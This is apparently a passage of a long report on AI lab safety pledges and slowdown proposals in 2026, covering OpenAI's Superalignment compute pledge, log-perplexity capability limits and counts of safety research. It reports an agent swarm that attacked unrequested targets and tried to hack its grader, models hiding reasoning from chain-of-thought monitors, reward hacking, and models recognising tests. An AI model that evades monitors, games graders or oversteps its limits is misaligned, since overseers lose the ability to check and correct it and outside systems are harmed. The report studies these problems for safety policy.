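Trask took the headcounts from LinkedIn and compared all of Google's signatories with the staff of Google DeepMind. Some of those signatories work elsewhere in Google, so DeepMind's true share is probably lower. Across the three companies with estimates, about 4% of staff signed. The signatories are a small minority, but they come from well beyond the safety teams and include engineers who work on pretraining, a recruiter and several salespeople. By early August there were 1,324 signatures, according to Willison, including Sutskever's. Mowshowitz found that xAI was the only company conspicuously missing.

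Signing was probably riskier at some companies than at others. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so an Anthropic employee risked little by signing. Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories chose to stay anonymous, which suggests that some did see a risk. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, wrote of once wishing that big improvements in training were easier to find, and added, "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

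Nate Soares of MIRI read the text clause by clause and concluded that it still played down the danger. The phrase "emerging risks", for instance, could mean that summer's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks the authors were right to choose it deliberately, because fewer people would have signed a plainer text. The vagueness also limits what a signature shows about the signer's views, since someone who thought catastrophe unlikely could reasonably sign a request for tools that might one day be useful.

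The day after publication, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to a Reuters chronicle in the Cyprus Mail, Brockman announced it with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" moments after the company admitted that it was less and less able to control or even monitor its systems.

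Three days later, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reported that the company's main method of monitoring its models was getting less reliable. The method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If developers reward only the results, not the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. But Pachocki wrote that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and as pretraining improves, they can do more without writing anything down.

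He was also uneasy about alignment. Rewarding good behaviour usually works, but it depends on which situations the training covered. The Hugging Face agents, for example, obeyed a rule against manipulating people but broke into systems that were out of bounds. Training on well-chosen text has a different weakness, because a model later trained hard on difficult goals can learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to reach them.

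He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", wording that leaves room to continue at that speed for now. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had shared safety standards, and he asked governments to make international coordination a top priority. He said OpenAI would withhold further scaling "as needed" but did not specify what would make this necessary.

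In the same essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but had not prioritized this because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research were more urgent. He said OpenAI focuses its research on self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The first of the company's three main goals is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. That researcher could also speed up the development of more capable models, so outsiders cannot classify the project as purely safety or capability work.

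On the same day, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte* criticises Pachocki for warning about a race that his own company is helping to lead, and for offering still more advanced AI as the remedy. Pachocki answers that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI against hackers and rogue agents. He calls this the strongest argument for continuing quickly, but adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

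On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned from Anthropic in protest. Hubinger then gave the estimate mentioned earlier, a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, in a post quoted in the Cyprus Mail. The "we" includes Hubinger's colleagues, but Hubinger made no promise about what any of them would do.

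Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he wanted every lab to act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

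By pacing he meant taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outsiders to confirm it, and not a halt to training. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier lab gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever others did.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
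- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought today's models were worth studying, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) lists interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), security and testing as other uses for the time.

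This is a reasonable defence of Amodei's position in 2023, but the pause letter did say what the time was for, and some of it, such as arranging for outside experts to audit the labs, didn't depend on having better models to study. The argument also does little to explain his position in January 2026, when models already worked as agents and he objected that autocracies would not stop. By September he believed that a coordinated slowdown could work without giving up America's lead. The incidents and the faster progress had made slowing down look more urgent, but they had not weakened the competition with China.

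Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial competition worsens the risks, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He doubted that the industry should police itself at all. Puel noted that no lab had previously committed to such measures without coordination, though he thought them modest.

### The replies

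Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. A day later he added that labs did not need to wait for legislation or antitrust relief before starting. He went further than Amodei, who had said that some forms of coordination would need government support.

Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Sharma, he had suggested in July that labs let competitors examine their models before release. Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path and linked it to his own July proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release.

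Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors and wanted mechanisms to make the proposals "more than just talk", but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology. The Indian Express reports that he also announced a code of conduct for Microsoft's own models. Suleyman told Reuters that everyone shared the aim of trying "to control a superintelligence", and expected this to be the greatest challenge of the century. Six months earlier, Microsoft had relieved him of other duties so he could build better models.

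Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that each lab should set its own pace and that the prospect of paying for any harm already gave labs a strong incentive to be careful. This argument works better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the labs their chips, rejected a pause, arguing that progress needs more powerful systems. Shortly before Amodei's essay, he had accused the labs of stressing security because they were about to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Huang also has a commercial interest, since a slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip orders. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the labs that were asking for relief from competition rules a cartel.

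### A limit on capability

On 14 September, Altman named two ways AI could go very badly, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The first was his usual worry, that a single person or company would gain too much power, and the second was that humans would lose control of the future to AI. By 30 November, loss of control came first, and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

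Their reasoning differs from most earlier warnings because it does not depend on AI having bad goals. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They therefore proposed limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and wanted labs to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and asked other labs to say the same. This extended the company's rule to building a superintelligence, whereas a year earlier it had applied only to deploying one.

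A limit on capability needs a unit of measurement, and Pachocki had suggested one, log-perplexity, on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers calculate log-perplexity by taking the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next and averaging −log *p* over a long text, so lower scores mean better predictions. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to 47%.

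Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but did not know what they would be. He feared that AI might soon discover much better pretraining methods, perhaps as early as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring would not keep up. He wanted labs to agree on a first limit and on a specific achievement that would let them pass it, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

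He admitted several weaknesses. Labs use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go. It also misses improvements made after pretraining, including the ability to reason step by step.

On 4 December Kaplan illustrated that last weakness with figures. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports his comparison of models' pretraining loss (the same measure as log-perplexity) with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5, and o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. Reinforcement learning had made the later models much more capable with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped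 GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argued that labs could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores. Some of Anthropic's results support this worry. Among its recent models, those with more pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour in automated tests, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that the larger models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested.

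He preferred to combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, embedded auditors, and a waiting period before a lab uses a new model internally to develop the next. He accepted Pachocki's concern that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The two scientists disagree about which measure to use, but both want labs to accept some restraint before building the next generation of models.

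### What changed and who is bound

In 2023 signatories argued about systems that might exist one day. By September 2026 Amodei and Pachocki could cite break-ins that had already happened, some at their own companies. Outsiders can check those incidents, but a swarm that takes over the internet is still a forecast.

Lab leaders' proposals also changed. Amodei wrote in September that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders had mentioned a cap on capability growth as one option for governing a distant technology. In November 2026, they wanted the industry to agree on a limit for models that labs might soon train.

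The number of signatories from the labs also grew sharply. In 2023, lab scientists such as Sutskever signed the extinction statement alongside chief executives. More than a thousand employees, including sales staff, later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and two companies endorsed it.

Promises changed less. Most of the texts ask somebody else to act, usually governments or rival labs.

| Text | Who should act | What the speaker's own lab promised | Could outsiders check it? |
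|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All labs, or else governments | Nothing | No pledge |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Nothing | No pledge |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Governments and developers | Nothing, as the main lab chiefs did not sign | No pledge |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Companies and governments | No limit on its own pace | No pledge to slow down |
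| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government | Nothing | No pledge |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | Labs and governments | To withhold scaling "as needed" | No, because it has no threshold |
| Hubinger's estimate, September 2026 | Nobody in particular | Nothing | No pledge |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Labs and governments | Embedded evaluators | Yes, by asking the evaluators |
| Altman's reply, September 2026 | Other labs | Embedded evaluators | Yes, by asking the evaluators |
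| OpenAI, November 2026 | Other labs | Never to build superintelligence that surrenders human control | No, because it has no test for surrendering control |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI | To keep publishing its perplexity scores | Partly |
| Kaplan's reply, December 2026 | Labs | No new limit, though he published Anthropic's loss figures | No pledge |

Outsiders can only partly check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to publish its scores. They will notice if the figures stop, but they cannot recalculate them because the company uses private code. The proposed limits are less of a pledge than that promise. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a lab that broke it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* (2026) points out.

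Amodei published a second essay on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. He still opposed a pause, but asked for binding legislation and announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable successors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. An evaluator inside the company could check these commitments because they concern only Anthropic and have set durations.

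The value of embedded evaluators depends on how much they can see. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called embedded evaluators an excellent commitment but judged that it had not fully held up in practice. The labs had let evaluators in without showing them everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets.

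## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the 20% compute pledge

In October 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *MIT Technology Review* that his new focus was preventing an artificial superintelligence from going rogue (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI had already committed a team and a share of its compute to this problem and set a deadline, so outsiders can check his statement more easily than most. Journalists, senators and lawyers have since asked what happened to all three commitments.

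### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead it together. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said in a footnote that success would mean producing evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

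Most of the company's previous alignment team joined the new one, according to a post by Leike reported in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The main additions were Sutskever's attention and the compute, and Leike remarked that 20% "is not a small amount".

To trust the automated alignment researcher that it planned to build, the team needed three things.

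- **A way to train it on work that people cannot judge.** In scalable oversight, AI assistants help people evaluate another AI's work, for example by pointing out bugs in a program too long for anyone to read. The team also wanted to understand how a model extends what it learns on supervised tasks to tasks nobody can supervise.
- **Checks on the trained model.** Software would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
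- **A test of the whole process.** The team would train some models to be misaligned on purpose and see whether its checks caught them.

Aligning the first automated researcher is the hardest part of the plan. People would have to do it without the system's help, and if they got it slightly wrong, the system might pass the error on to every later system it worked on.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

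The team published its best-known result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al.), in December 2023. The paper tested whether a supervisor can get good work out of a much more capable model. Nobody had a superhuman model to test, so the researchers used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superintelligence.

1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
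2. They trained the large model, the "student", on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. This score was the ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling the student had closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

To use invented numbers, if the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 90%, a student that gets 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would recover none of it. The team hoped for more because a large model has often learned to do the task in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted.

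The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. When the smallest supervisor taught the largest student, the student recovered only about 25%. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by changing the training objective to also reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels.

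Other tasks went less well. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, though training in steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, helped. The third task was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of several chatbot answers people will prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Additional training on the text of the answers, without the human ratings, raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

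Reward modelling matters most of the three because labs use it to align their chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without improvements. They called their own methods proofs of concept, since none worked on every task, and did not recommend using them in real products.

They also thought their set-up might be easier than the real problem, for two reasons. First, a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so it could learn to reproduce its human supervisors' mistakes. Today's large models have had no such practice at predicting small ones, although the student models in the experiment did copy some errors, with larger students copying fewer. Second, pretraining text contains many human answers to tasks like these, but no superhuman answers for a superhuman model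 to learn from. While developing their methods, the researchers also repeatedly checked them against the correct answers, which someone supervising a superintelligence would not have. They kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of these checks.

Later theory supports the caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how far a student model's errors can fall, which depend mainly on the quality of the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to generalise well and its confidence has to match its accuracy, and a student that trains for too long picks up the supervisor's mistakes. People would therefore still have to be fairly good supervisors, which OpenAI had doubted they could be.

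In the same month OpenAI, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman systems. The grants funded academics and students who had no claim on OpenAI's own chips. The sum is about 0.2% of the estimated $5 billion that the company spent on research compute in 2024.

### The refused requests

The paper shows that the team had access to OpenAI's best model at the time, but fine-tuning a finished model takes far less compute than training a new one. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and one said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

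OpenAI allocated its compute every quarter. Between allocations, researchers could request "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects. According to Kahn's sources, the company's leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's flex requests, even though the team's total use was far below the promised level. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

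In November 2023, about a month after his interview appeared, Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman. Nearly all the staff objected, Altman came back within days, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had no further role in the team and that nobody else on it had enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five sources said access to chips got worse after that, but one said it had been a problem from the start.

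If the team had what it needed until November, the pledge was working, and a fight over who should run the company caused it to fail. If the team's requests failed from the beginning, the company's leaders never gave the work the priority they had announced, even with the chief scientist asking for the chips. Both accounts could be partly true, since a small problem could have become a serious one, but Kahn's sources gave no quarterly figures that would show how small it was at first.

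A 2026 *New Yorker* investigation based on internal memos and notes gave a more exact number. According to Tech Brew's summary, it found that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. Old chips have less memory and run more slowly, which hinders research on the largest models, so even that percentage may overstate the team's resources. The figure is consistent with Kahn's report but may not independently confirm it, because both could rest on the recollections of the same few people. OpenAI has never published its own figure.

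### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike followed within days. Leike wrote publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote his appeal to former colleagues to take the arrival of AGI seriously and change the company's culture themselves. Leike was more measured about compute than Kahn's anonymous sources. He said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and was sometimes short of compute, but he did not say that OpenAI had broken a promise.

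Sutskever, by contrast, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. This is only weak evidence that he was satisfied because, according to Kahn, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that it embarrassed him, and that OpenAI had never used it. But people who left in early 2024 had reason to fear it, so criticism from any of them is more informative than praise.

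OpenAI then broke up the team and gave the roughly 25 remaining members other positions. It told Bloomberg News that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help the company reach its safety goals, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI said the change had begun "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI was already dismantling the team before the team's leaders announced they were leaving, and their exit cannot be the whole reason.

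Integration can be a good way to do safety work. An alignment researcher who works alongside the people training the next model may influence that model more than one who publishes papers on a separate team. Integration also fits Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike, which called for tight feedback loops and rigorous testing. Kahn took this as a shift from theories about future systems to tests of models under development. But a separate team has its own budget, so its members know when they are short of resources. Once OpenAI had dispersed the team, hardly anyone could add up the resources the work was getting.

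OpenAI kept its plan to build an automated researcher after the Superalignment team ended. In 2023 the researcher was supposed to solve alignment. By September 2026, when Sutskever's successor, Pachocki, listed an automated researcher among OpenAI's main goals, the company also needed it to keep up with competitors.

### What the 20% referred to

OpenAI pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the amount. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the last.

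The words "to date" make a large difference because OpenAI grew so quickly. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), puts the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If OpenAI had secured close to the 2023 figure by that July, a fifth of its compute was about 0.04 gigawatts. The table shows what share of each year's total each reading of the pledge would have required.

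| Reading of the pledge | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, every year (0.04 GW) | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, divided over four years (0.01 GW a year) | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has that year | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Under the last reading, the pledge would have required 0.38 gigawatts by 2025, 38 times as much as under the middle one. These figures are rough. "Secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the pledge larger. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so a fixed stock of 2023 chips shrinks faster as a share of total computing than as a share of total power use.

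The slowest schedule would also take up the smallest share of OpenAI's computing capacity. Suppose OpenAI promised 5% of its 2023 stock of compute a year for four years, or 20% in all, but supplied only 1% or 2% in each of the first three. It would then owe between 14% and 17% in the final year, which is at most 0.034 gigawatts, or less than 2% of its 2025 capacity. On this reading, a team that got 1% to 2% in its first year was on schedule, and OpenAI has until July 2027 to supply the rest. But this schedule makes little sense for research, because a team with four years to solve a problem needs chips early, when it is still finding out which methods work.

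Friar's figures also suggest that executives might have refused the requests because the chips could bring in revenue. Annualised revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 0.04 gigawatts corresponds to $400 million of revenue a year. The cost of giving those chips to alignment is uncertain, since many would otherwise have gone to other research rather than to paying customers. Still, Friar writes that more compute in these years would have brought in customers and revenue faster. The pledge was a large sacrifice for OpenAI in 2023, and keeping it on the first reading would have been a costly signal, but by 2025 the same chips were a minor expense.

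### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what the percentage was. Their wording omitted the phrase "to date" from the original pledge and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general.

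Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. Kwon added that the promise had always applied to safety work throughout the company, not to a single team. Altman repeated this in a post the next day, which NDTV reproduces, describing the commitment as at least 20% for safety efforts "across the entire company". Neither said what percentage safety work was receiving.

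The 2023 announcement supports part of this defence. OpenAI pledged the compute to solving a problem and said it expected many teams to contribute. Critics who say the company owed the full 20% to the Superalignment team go beyond the announcement, although it called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and gave readers little reason to expect that most of the compute would go elsewhere.

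The rest of the defence is harder to reconcile with the announcement, which separated the new work from OpenAI's existing safety efforts. If those efforts count towards the 20%, OpenAI could keep its promise without devoting any more compute to superintelligence. It could, for example, count the compute for a filter that stops ChatGPT from helping with fraud, which is useful but does nothing about the danger the pledge was meant to address.

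OpenAI did not disclose the real share even when senators asked for it and former staff accused the company of neglect, which is also some evidence that the share was low. Keeping information from competitors is a weak reason for this secrecy, since from a percentage for safety as a whole they would have learned very little about how OpenAI divided its chips.

### Later closures

Safety staff continued to leave. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He thought those who left had given up individually, without coordinating. This is one former employee's count and depends on whose work he considered relevant.

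In October 2024 OpenAI began to break up its AGI Readiness team as Miles Brundage, its senior adviser for AGI readiness, left the company. The team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and was particularly concerned that a few companies might end up with most of the world's AI capability. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that, according to Campbell, the company offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do. She told the jury that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without such work. Musk's lawyers had called her, and Musk owns a competing lab, but her account of the closure matches how OpenAI had treated the Superalignment team.

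OpenAI's side also asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took huge amounts of compute, which the company obtained through deals such as the one with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said that the mission did not necessarily need it. The Superalignment plan is evidence against her on this point, since it relied on vast amounts of compute. A lab would have needed either rich investors or products that sold well to carry it out.

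OpenAI disbanded a third group, its Mission Alignment team, in February 2026. Despite its name, the team mainly explained the company's mission to staff and the public, so its closure reveals little about research on controlling superintelligence.

When *New Yorker* reporters asked to speak to OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run safety projects, or at least "safety-adjacent" ones. The representative may not have recognised the term, since OpenAI had alignment researchers at the time, but the company had publicly announced in 2023 that it was hiring for this work.

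### How far the case generalises

Sutskever's declaration seems to have described his own priorities accurately. He led the team, put his name on its main paper, and later founded a company devoted to safe superintelligence. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue the same research. Readers were mistaken only if they assumed that the chief scientist's priority was also the company's. Sutskever could choose what he worked on, but other executives had a say in who got the chips, and he lost his influence over those executives within weeks of the interview.

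According to all accounts except OpenAI's own, which contain no figures, the Superalignment team received a small fraction of the compute most people thought OpenAI had promised. This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders prioritized other uses of compute over superintelligence alignment in 2023 and 2024. They may still have meant the pledge when they made it. OpenAI was then a third of its 2024 size, and they may not have foreseen how much compute they would want for customers and new models.

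Whether other labs would behave the same way depends on why the Superalignment team never received the promised compute. Every frontier lab faces pressure to serve customers and train its next model, so if that was the main cause, similar promises will be at risk elsewhere. Another possible cause, the failed attempt by the head of a research team to remove the chief executive, is a much rarer kind of event. OpenAI's leaders may also have come to believe that testing current models was a better use of chips than preparing for superintelligence, in which case they could have changed the research while still fearing superintelligence. All three causes probably contributed, and one company's history is not enough to separate them.

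People know about this shortfall because OpenAI published a number and then lost staff who were willing to talk about it. Its main rivals made no comparable pledge, so they had none to break. Ranking labs by their broken promises would put OpenAI last partly because it had been unusually specific, and would encourage the others to be vague.

Finally, the case covers two years at OpenAI, and the company has changed a great deal since. Its 20% overhead for monitoring its existing models dates from 2026 and is a separate commitment from the 2023 pledge. That overhead could be large even if long-term alignment research is still short of compute, or the two could have grown together. To find out, an outsider would need a regular account of how much compute goes to each kind of safety work, which the Superalignment team itself never had.

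## Safety's share of papers, hiring and spending

Until September 2026, outsiders could estimate how much of a lab's effort went to safety only by counting what the lab made public, mainly papers and job adverts. That month Anthropic published the share of its research compute that went to safety, and soon afterwards it disclosed some of its accounts in its application to sell shares. These measures are hard to compare because they are based on different definitions of safety.

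### Safety papers by topic

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers on "safe AI development" that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They use the term for technical work on building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. It excludes fixes for models already in use and technical work on governance, such as making models harder to steal. To find the papers, they read through the companies' websites and searched a public archive for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They then put each paper under the topic that fitted it best and used a language model to check their choices.

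| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (study of a model's inner workings) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty about what a model believes | 3 |
| Safety by design, for example through formal proofs of how a system will behave | 2 |
| Unlearning (making a model worse at dangerous tasks) | 2 |
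| Model organisms (models that researchers build to misbehave, in order to study them) | 1 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues collected only safety papers, so their figures show how the companies divided their safety output but not how large it was relative to their other research. Seven papers, or 9%, were on the topics closest to loss of control: power-seeking, honesty, model organisms and the control of misaligned models. That understates the work on loss of control, because the human feedback papers include attempts to supervise systems more capable than people. Delaney and colleagues discuss the Superalignment team's weak-to-strong experiments under that heading, alongside methods that keep today's chatbots from offending users.

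Companies also do research that they never publish, so Delaney and colleagues looked at companies' incentives to pursue each topic, considering whether the work would improve their reputation, help them comply with regulation or make their products more useful. Companies have good reason to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it helps to sell chatbots. Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, was too undeveloped to do much for a company's reputation in 2024.

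"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" lists three topics that have few or no papers and that companies will probably still have little commercial reason to study: model organisms, interacting AI systems and safety by design. It concludes that progress on these topics may be slow without money or effort from governments, philanthropists or universities. The analysis leaves out the values of the companies' leaders because it was unclear how those values would affect the choice of topics.

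That makes the three topics a useful test of the warnings. A lab whose leaders fear losing control of AI should be more willing than others to fund safety work that does little for sales, but the three companies together published only three papers on these topics in two and a half years. Unpublished work could explain some of the gap. Still, the companies had published no safety papers on interacting AI systems two years before a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

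There were also no papers on controlling possibly misaligned models, but Delaney and colleagues did not list this among the topics likely to stay neglected. A company that runs thousands of agents needs such control to protect itself. By August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time and screened every action before it happened, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

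### Companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses a much wider definition of safety research, which allows it to compare safety papers with other papers. It counts technical and policy research on reducing harm from AI or making models more reliable, whether before or after release. The sample runs from January 2020 to March 2025 and covers the three companies above, Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. OpenAI's o3-mini model helped sort the papers.

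One study classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI as safety or reliability research, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. It lists another 2,157 company papers and 6,104 university papers under generative AI as a whole. These two totals apparently exclude the safety papers, since all four numbers add up to 9,439. If so, safety and reliability research made up about 15% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'.

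Adjusted for shared authorship, generative AI papers from companies averaged about 78 citations each, against 22 for university papers. Strauss and colleagues worry that this influence lets a few companies decide which risks the field studies. They found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on bias had moved almost entirely to universities. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with what the team considered high-risk subjects in real use, such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance.

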